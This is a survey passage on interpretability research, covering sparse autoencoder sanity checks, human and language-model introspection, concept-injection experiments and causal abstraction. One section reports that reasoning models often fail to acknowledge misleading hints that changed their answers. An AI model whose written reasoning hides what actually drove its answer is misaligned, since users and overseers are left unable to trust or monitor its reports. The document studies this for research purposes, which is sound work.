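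The result has limits. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably worse than trained ones, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in single-layer models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues also found that autoencoders recovered much more from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues accept that some features in trained models clearly come from learning, but they object to using a high average score as proof that features were learned.

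A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They began by testing autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

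When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3. So autoencoders can find the right features under some conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show whether they have.

The team then trained autoencoders on real language models, with either the directions in the dictionary or the patterns that activate the features frozen at random values. In another version, the directions could move only slightly from a random start. If the standard tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned the model's own features, these versions should do much worse.

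| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of explanation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model through its features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with slightly movable directions is less random than it sounds, because the directions could still learn quite a lot. Each one had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction starts out almost perpendicular to any given feature. Turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises the similarity between them to about 0.6.

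The editing score is harder to dismiss, because researchers often treat a successful edit as the strongest evidence that a feature is real. But edits using features from a partly random dictionary changed a model's answers just as precisely. An edit shows that a direction affects the answer, as it did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude, but many other directions may affect it too.

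## Can people or language models say how they reached an answer?

The easiest way to find out how someone solved a problem is to ask. If people and language models could describe their own processes accurately, researchers would need a theory much less. Experimenters have tested such descriptions by setting up situations in which they already know part of what caused the answer.

### How people explain their own choices

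In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 students memorise word pairs, such as "ocean-moon". The students then named the first example they could think of in various categories, including detergents. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight cues of this kind, learning the related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%.

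The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when asked why they had given each answer, though nearly all of them could remember the pairs. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. When asked directly whether the pairs had influenced them, about a third said they probably had, but these reports matched the real influence poorly. For some words, no students reported an influence even though the cue had worked, while for another, more than twice as many reported an influence as the cue had actually swayed.

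The students' reasons may still have been partly true. About half of those who gave the expected word after learning the pairs would probably have given it anyway, and the detergent a student's mother used may well have influenced the answer. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may have been only one of several causes.

One proposal is that people asked to explain a response judge what would plausibly cause such a response, using beliefs from their culture or their own experience, rather than looking back at the process that produced it. If so, an outsider with the same beliefs should give the same explanation.

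Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction. Students read a long job application and rated the applicant in four ways. The experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The students estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. A second group, the observers, never saw the application and guessed how such details would affect their ratings. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

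| Rating | Students' reports and the real effects | Students' reports and observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Each correlation covers only five details, so the figures are rough. The students were right about what affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. An accurate report therefore doesn't by itself show that people can observe their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson suggest treating a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

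People will also explain choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when counting swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

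People explained the swapped choices with about as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had chosen, praising a smile while looking at a photograph of someone solemn. So people sometimes kept a trace of the original choice even when they missed the swap.

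The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped jams that people had tasted and teas they had smelled, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half of the swaps.

### When people's reports can be accurate

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that accuracy depends on what the experimenter asks and when. In their model, people can report what they are paying attention to, which is in their short-term memory. People asked about something they never attended to have to infer an answer. The students in the detergent experiment had attended to the word pairs while memorising them, but probably never to how the pairs affected a later answer.

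People's reports of how they reached an answer should be most accurate when they think aloud as they work. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might say, "six fours are 24, write 4 and carry 2". They don't need a theory of how their mind works to say this, because they are using those numbers to get the answer.

However, Ericsson and Simon check what people say against other evidence. Someone who says they solved a problem by dividing it into smaller goals might be guessing that this is how people solve such problems. They are much less likely to be guessing if they name particular goals that suit the problem and fit other evidence about how they solved it.

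Thinking aloud still leaves a lot out. The person doing the multiplication can't say how "six fours" brought 24 to mind. Nisbett and Wilson say their experiments don't rule out that people could sometimes report a process accurately, for example if interrupted partway through.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. People can often report the steps of slow, deliberate thinking, but they are much worse at identifying what influenced a quick judgment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) likewise write that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, step-by-step computations.

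### How language models explain their own answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its answer to 36 + 59 described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced a different method inside the model. Dehaene and Naccache compare this mismatch with choice blindness and other cases in which people misdescribe their own mental processes.

Haiku had been trained on many texts in which people explain addition by carrying, and probably on none that described its own method. Anyone who learned addition in school could have given the same explanation without examining the model. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the explanation is therefore no evidence that Haiku had access to its own process.

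The way a transformer works doesn't rule out a model having access to how it reached an answer. Haiku wrote its explanation after the sum, and attention can bring forward information from earlier positions in the text. But ordinary training doesn't compare a model's explanation with the computation it describes, so a model can learn to give convincing explanations without learning to give true ones.

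Researchers have also compared models with outside observers, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes two such studies with different results. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

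Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder's model may have achieved its positive result by working out what it would answer and then describing that answer. Someone can similarly predict their own order at a restaurant by imagining the menu, without knowing why they like the food.

### How often does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This resembles thinking aloud. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can help produce the answer, but it doesn't always. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it in 2023, the effect on the final answer varied widely from task to task.

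Another way to test the reasoning is to add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. Miles Turpin and colleagues did something similar in 2023 by giving models example questions whose first option was always right. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but generally gave other reasons for choosing it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives more recent figures for open models that write their reasoning separately from the answer. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the answer, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 88% of the time and in their answer about 33% of the time. In 11.8% of cases, they mentioned it in neither.

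The 88% is easy to overrate because it comes from a keyword search. A model that wrote "the hint says B, but I should work this out myself" and then chose B would count as mentioning the hint, even though it had denied relying on it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often the reasoning acknowledged *using* the hint. The average was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The two studies also tested different models, so the stricter count may explain only part of the gap.

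There is probably no single rate at which language models acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports large differences between model families, and all of them acknowledged hints less often when the hints relied on social pressure than when they involved breaking a rule.

A model that mentions a hint in its reasoning but not in its answer isn't necessarily hiding something, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. But a user who sees only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence. A reader of the full reasoning can learn from a mention of the hint, but the hint may have had an effect even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

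### Planting a concept and asking about it

Hints are part of the text, so a model can mention one without access to its own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) instead put a concept directly into the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected it.

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials. Lindsey then added the vector to the residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

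The model had to report detecting something before it named the concept. Otherwise, the injection might make it write the word, and it could then base its report on its own text. On one trial, a model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

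Another of Lindsey's experiments is a little like choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the bread vector into its activations before that point, the model more often claimed, wrongly, that it had intended the word. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

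### Simpler explanations of the injection results

A model might detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its usable replies at the best layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 32% and 13%. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple".

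The models' wrong guesses didn't tend to be related to the injected concept, which is evidence that the models couldn't partly read it. Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen still reported an injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. So at least some of the correct names came from the injection continuing to push Qwen towards the word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because the models detect something real and then make up what it was.

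Lederman and Mahowald also found that injections could make Qwen agree with strange claims. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. But at some layers it said yes most often to the question about itself, and they conclude that the detection there is genuine.

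Singh and colleagues question what the models detect in Lindsey's test. Something is odd on every trial with an injection, so a model could succeed by responding to oddness in general. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injections on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

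Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight smaller open models did not detect changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered parts of it and compared the models' reports with those from unaltered runs. The score is the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection rating than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007.

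The models' activations did contain information about whether Ferrara had altered the run. In two of the models, a simple classifier that read the activations was right about this 96% and 75% of the time. Another model gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial, but it was less confident in that answer when Ferrara had altered the run.

A model's poor result may partly reflect how researchers ask the question. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that injecting a concept had almost no effect on a model's answers by default. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the model identified injections 39.9% of the time and gave false alarms on 0.8% of trials.

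### Do the replies answer the critics?

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind these reports in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between them in each direction. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. A single "say yes" direction can't explain this, because if one injection pushed the model towards "yes", the opposite injection should push it towards "no".

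Researchers traced the model's reports of injections to two stages. Some features make the model answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to an injection and suppress the first group. Before its chat training, Gemma lacked this circuit and reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were.

This is good evidence against a simple tendency to say yes. It doesn't rule out the later objection from Singh and colleagues, because a circuit of this kind could also respond to odd text.

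Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test with that criticism in mind. They listed ten words in a prompt and either injected a concept at the position of one word or injected nothing. The model had to name the position of the injection or answer "none". The text was the same either way, and guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

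| Model | Named the right position | Correctly answered "none" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and the results depended heavily on the labels. When the ten positions were labelled with digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

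Zou and colleagues then found one or two attention heads in each model that help determine which position the model names. When they made these heads attend to a different position, the models' most common answer was that position. A general sense that something is odd wouldn't identify the position, so these models have more specific information than the earlier tests could show.

This result is compatible with Ferrara's, although both studies tested models of similar size. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept the 300 concepts it located most accurately. They showed that small models can report some changes under these favourable conditions. Ferrara tried a wider range of changes and found that models usually don't report them.

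Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "introspection". Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change in the right way. Singh and colleagues require evidence that the model represents its own state *as* its own state. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold and be right every time. Under either definition, reporting that something changed at position six is much easier than explaining how one added two numbers.

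### What a report is evidence of

People who think aloud give good evidence of the steps they are attending to. When they explain afterwards why they liked someone or bought a particular pair of stockings, they mainly reveal what they believe causes such choices. A language model's explanation of a finished answer is mainly evidence of what it has learned about how such answers are usually explained. Its written reasoning can show information it used, but may leave out what decided the answer even when the argument looks complete. When a model reports a concept that researchers injected into its activations, the report is better evidence that something changed than of which concept was injected.

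Nobody could have told from the students' and Haiku's explanations alone that they were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson knew the students were mistaken because they had chosen who learned which word pairs. Lindsey and colleagues could tell that Haiku's explanation was wrong because they had traced how it added. Ericsson and Simon compare verbal reports to a pan balance, because scientists need at least a rough theory of how either one works to use it.

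A model's report can still give researchers something to test. If Haiku really carried the 1, blocking the part that did so should make it answer 85 instead of 95. Researchers may also be able to train models to give better reports. Ferrara found that a model trained to report one kind of alteration correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the alterations pushed its activations in directions not used in training. But that training required someone to know which runs were altered. Likewise, to train a model to explain its addition truthfully, researchers would first have to know how it adds.

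## Why can several explanations fit the same system?

People's reports of their own thinking can be wrong, so psychologists often measure behaviour instead, for example by timing answers. Timings are more reliable than these reports, but two quite different processes can take the same amount of time.

### Searching a list in memory

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed students a list of one to six digits and, two seconds later, a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it hadn't. They rarely made mistakes, but they took longer when the list was longer. For a list of *n* digits, the average time was close to

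time = 397 + 38*n* milliseconds

Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at about 38 milliseconds each. The other 397 milliseconds cover everything else, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever. Sternberg also inferred that people go through the whole list even after finding the digit, because "yes" and "no" times rose about equally steeply as the list grew. If the students had stopped at a match, they would have checked only about half the list before a typical "yes", so their "yes" times should have risen half as steeply as their "no" times.

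The obvious rival explanation is that people compare the test digit with the whole list at once. Sternberg could rule out some versions of this. Suppose each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, varies randomly (following an exponential distribution), and isn't affected by the others. Someone with four digits in memory has to wait for the slowest comparison, which takes on average 38 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼), or about 79 milliseconds. Comparing one at a time takes 4 × 38, or 152 milliseconds. The students' times rose too steeply to fit this simultaneous version.

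But the comparisons might share a limited supply of attention. With four digits in memory, each comparison would run at a quarter of its full speed and take 152 milliseconds, and all four would finish together. With *n* digits, each would take 38*n* milliseconds, the same time as *n* comparisons in a row. In the early 1970s, James Townsend showed that the two kinds of process can match even in how the times vary from trial to trial, provided that when one comparison finishes, its share of attention goes to the others.

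Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, complained that many psychologists still took a steadily rising line as a sign of one-at-a-time search. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart", but review experiments that can distinguish them. One method is to slow particular comparisons. If an experimenter can delay either of two comparisons by 20 milliseconds, delaying both should add 40 milliseconds when people make them one after the other. It should add only about 20 when people make them at the same time, because the delays overlap. In memory experiments of this kind, some people seemed to search one item at a time and others in parallel.

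Researchers have also varied the number of targets in pictures that people search. Using this method, Thornton and Gilden (2007) found that limited-capacity parallel search better explained many tasks that psychologists had thought involved checking one item at a time. The dispute continues for memory, where Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and still favoured a one-at-a-time search of the whole list, according to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*.

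### Anderson's argument about mental images

In 1978, John Anderson, who developed the ACT-R architecture, argued that the problem is much more general. Psychologists were then debating mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found that when people judge whether two drawings show the same object, they take longer the further one drawing has to be turned to match the other. Some psychologists thought people rotate something like a picture in their heads, while others thought people store a description, more like a set of sentences, and update it.

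Anderson pointed out that a theory of this kind has two parts, a form of representation and the processes that work on it, and that behaviour tests only the two together. Imagine someone who has to say where the hour hand of a clock will be in three hours. They might picture the hand at 3 and turn it a quarter of a circle, or they might store the number 3 and add 3. Both methods give 6. Anderson's recipe for building such a rival works for any process *P*, as long as the translation *T* from the old form into the new one keeps every distinction that matters:

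new process = translate back with *T*⁻¹, apply *P*, translate forward with *T*

Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth replied in 1979 that the translations may take time or effort, so a rival theory could give the same answers without being as good. Turning an imagined clock hand through nine hours should take longer than turning it through three, but adding 9 needn't take longer than adding 3. Such differences help only if a theory limits how much time or effort each step can take. Otherwise, someone who prefers the number theory can propose that people add one hour at a time, which would also make adding 9 take longer.

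Anderson accepted that brain data might settle what behaviour couldn't. Li, Kadohisa and colleagues (2020) tried this on the question of parallel search in *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data*. They analysed recordings of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys looking at pairs of objects. If the monkeys attended to one object at a time, all the neurons should respond to the same object at any given moment, whereas if they attended to both, some neurons should respond to each. The neurons tended to divide between the objects soon after they appeared and to converge on one later, so both sides of the debate were partly right about this task.

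The brain data could separate the two accounts because they contained information that was missing from the monkeys' answers. However, Li and colleagues had to assume that a neuron responds to only one object at any moment. If a neuron can respond to a blend of both objects, the same recordings might need a different interpretation.

### Two formulas for one light switch

Researchers can read every number in an artificial network, so they might expect to escape this problem. A good test case is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is how a stair light with a switch at each end works. Call the switches A and B, and write 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. At least two formulas give this result:

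(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | off |

Nobody could choose between the formulas by watching the light, but they have different intermediate steps, and those steps might be visible inside a network. Here is a network with two neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, that computes XOR:

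*h*₁ = A + B

*h*₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

Across the table's four rows, *h*₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2, *h*₂ is 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the output is 0, 1, 1 and 0. So *h*₁ is above zero whenever A or B is up, and *h*₂ is above zero only when both are. Nothing in the network corresponds to "A and not B", because its neurons have the same values when only A is up as when only B is up. The first formula is therefore clearly the better explanation of the two.

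### How many explanations fit a trained network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a trained network passes the usual tests. They call this property identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. They used networks small enough to search thoroughly, including one that computed XOR with two layers of three neurons each.

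They first tried every way of removing parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps. A neuron with values 0, 1, 1 and 2 could mean "A or B" if anything above 0.5 counts as 1, or "A and B" if the cut-off is 1.5. Later neurons rule out some of these readings, as they would in the two-neuron network, but each circuit still had about 536 consistent readings on average. This gave more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

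Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula and searching for neurons that behaved like its steps. They found 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could represent, and tested two of them on this network. Both passed, in a total of 159 places. As the number of neurons per layer grew from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

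Some of these figures make the problem look worse than it is. Many of the explanations differ only in where they locate a step, and a network may contain two working copies of that step, much as GPT-2 small has backup name movers. The circuit test is also lenient, because a circuit that can compute XOR on its own may not be the one the whole network relies on. But Méloux and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which they changed the steps and checked the effect on the answer, and two different formulas still passed.

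It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks that had to compute several functions at once, up to four, had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less capacity to spare. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

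### What counts as running an algorithm?

The stricter test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its steps can be matched to the network's internal states so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching step. Researchers check this with interchange interventions. They replace the value of part of the network with its value from another input, make the same swap in the algorithm, and compare the answers.

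In the two-neuron network, suppose that only B is up, so the light is on. Now replace *h*₂ with its value from when both switches are up, which is 1. The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. If any output above 0.5 means "on", the light is now off. The first formula gives the same answer, since "A or B" is still true and the swap has made "A and B" true. The score for a whole set of swaps is

interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm agree / all swaps tested

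Every possible swap of *h*₁ or *h*₂ agrees with the first formula, so the accuracy is 100%.

In a large network, a step may not correspond to any single neuron. Researchers therefore train a map that describes the activations in new coordinates, make the swap in those coordinates, and convert the result back. The map is usually linear, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to almost any network that solves it.

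The proof rests on five assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, as with finite pieces of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the exact input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, an unrestricted map can use a layer's activations to identify the input, look up the algorithm's output after the swap, and select activations that make the network produce that output. In effect, the map runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result. This doesn't work for the two-neuron network because it breaks the second assumption. Its neurons have the same values whether A or B is up, so no map could recover "A and not B" from them.

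This exception generally doesn't apply to large transformers. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps different inputs distinct, at least if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran tests on Pythia language models, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm checks whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse order. With a complicated enough map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

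This is a worse failure than having too many good explanations, because the method can match a network to an algorithm the network can't use. But the proof shows only that a perfect map exists, not that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on names that weren't in the maps' training data, accuracy was low, which exposed the false matches. Testing on new sentences with familiar names did not expose them.

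### Different features from the same model

Sparse autoencoders can also break the same model's activations into different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that writes it back were both within about 45 degrees of those of its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder. Of the roughly 131,000 features in an autoencoder trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

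Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders trained on a small Pythia model and still found that about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder's dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to explain, so a researcher with only one dictionary would have no reason to doubt them. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model uses.

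Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their features agree more, but only up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the sets of features will agree in the long run under certain conditions. One condition is that a single set of features best meets the training goal, and no amount of data can make that true.

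Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement when they looked beyond individual features. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure for Llama, but the GPT-2 study used a smaller model, smaller dictionaries and a looser matching rule. About half the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none.

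Removing the unstable features affected the model's predictions less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same subspace, a region of the activation space, in every run. Different sets of features can describe the same subspace, just as two people could describe positions on a sheet of paper with different pairs of arrows, one pair along its edges and the other along its diagonals.

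To test whether this could make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders nearly always found the other 80. A feature they learned for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was much easier to recover. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that this doesn't explain every unstable feature in a real model. Recovering the same plane across runs also doesn't show which directions within it the model uses, or whether the model uses any of them more than others.

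### What the remedies assume

One way to rule out unwanted explanations is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps, a Pythia model matched the algorithm better as it learned the task, and matched it almost perfectly only at the end of training, as you would expect if the model were gradually learning something like the algorithm. They were tempted to take this as support for linear maps but admitted that they couldn't formally justify the choice.

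The restriction assumes that models store information linearly, which may be false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses small networks that store a sequence in "onion" representations, in which symbols at different places in the sequence differ in scale instead of direction. A linear map could miss these. The paper also notes that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that used a non-linear representation for a step in its computation. Linear maps are therefore a sensible starting point for language models for now, but failing to find a step with one is only weak evidence that the step is absent.

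Another remedy is to keep only the parts of an explanation that reappear when researchers repeat the analysis. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for parts that stay the same across training runs and model sizes. They cite work in which the algorithm stayed roughly the same even when different components carried it out. Checking for stability can also expose the easily explained but meaningless features that autoencoders find in random networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared.

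This remedy assumes that a real mechanism will reappear and an artefact won't. All runs of the same kind of autoencoder are designed to use few features, so they could all produce the same artefact. A model might also rely heavily on a feature that it learned by chance and that other models lack. Repeating the autoencoder on one model avoids this second problem because the model stays the same.

A third approach allows that explanations can differ without disagreeing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. Its method makes variants of two models by changing parts of each that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model.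 If they don't, the two models probably share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what it is.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built networks that used six algorithms, four of which sorted the list first and two of which counted to find duplicates. On a scale where 1 means that the comparison method can't distinguish two networks, pairs that used different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting network scored 0.01. The method could therefore detect both broad and fine differences. It assumes that researchers can identify which parts of a network don't matter, which is hard when the network has backup components, and that linear comparisons of activations capture the differences that matter.

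### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers shouldn't assume there is one true way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can study an organ, its cells or the molecules inside them, and nobody thinks only one of these is real. On this view, which philosophers call explanatory pluralism, a good way to divide a network is one that helps with a particular purpose, such as controlling its output or detecting deception.

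Several explanations of the same system can all be acceptable when they describe different levels or make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results, so an engineer can use whichever makes the calculations easier.

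This argument is less convincing when the explanations disagree about something that could happen. Either XOR formula is enough to work out whether the stair light is on, but an electrician about to cut a wire needs to know which formula matches the wiring.

Interpretability researchers have had a similar argument about causal abstraction. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an interchange intervention can change a model's answer through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use. The resulting explanation would misdescribe how the model works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that researchers could still use the explanation to predict and control the model's behaviour.

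That reply is fair if the only goal is control. But a safety researcher may want to know what a model will do in an untested situation, without intervention. An explanation that relies on a dormant pathway could easily get that wrong, even if it predicted the result of every intervention so far. The perfect match between an algorithm and a random network fails by the pluralists' own standard, because it stopped predicting anything useful as soon as the names changed.

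## What would a testable theory of cognition have to provide?

An explanation that fits every result so far may be right, or just loose enough to fit almost any result. Psychologists and interpretability researchers have separately worked out what a theory needs for people to tell the difference, and their requirements overlap a good deal.

### Something definite to explain

In 2021, Denny Borsboom and colleagues described a five-step method for building psychological theories. Researchers choose the phenomena they want to explain, propose principles that might explain them, turn the principles into equations, check whether the equations reproduce the phenomena, and judge whether the whole theory is plausible and reasonably simple. Their main example begins with a pattern that Charles Spearman reported in 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even on tests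 as different as vocabulary and shape puzzles. Psychologists have found this pattern so often that a theorist can rely on it.

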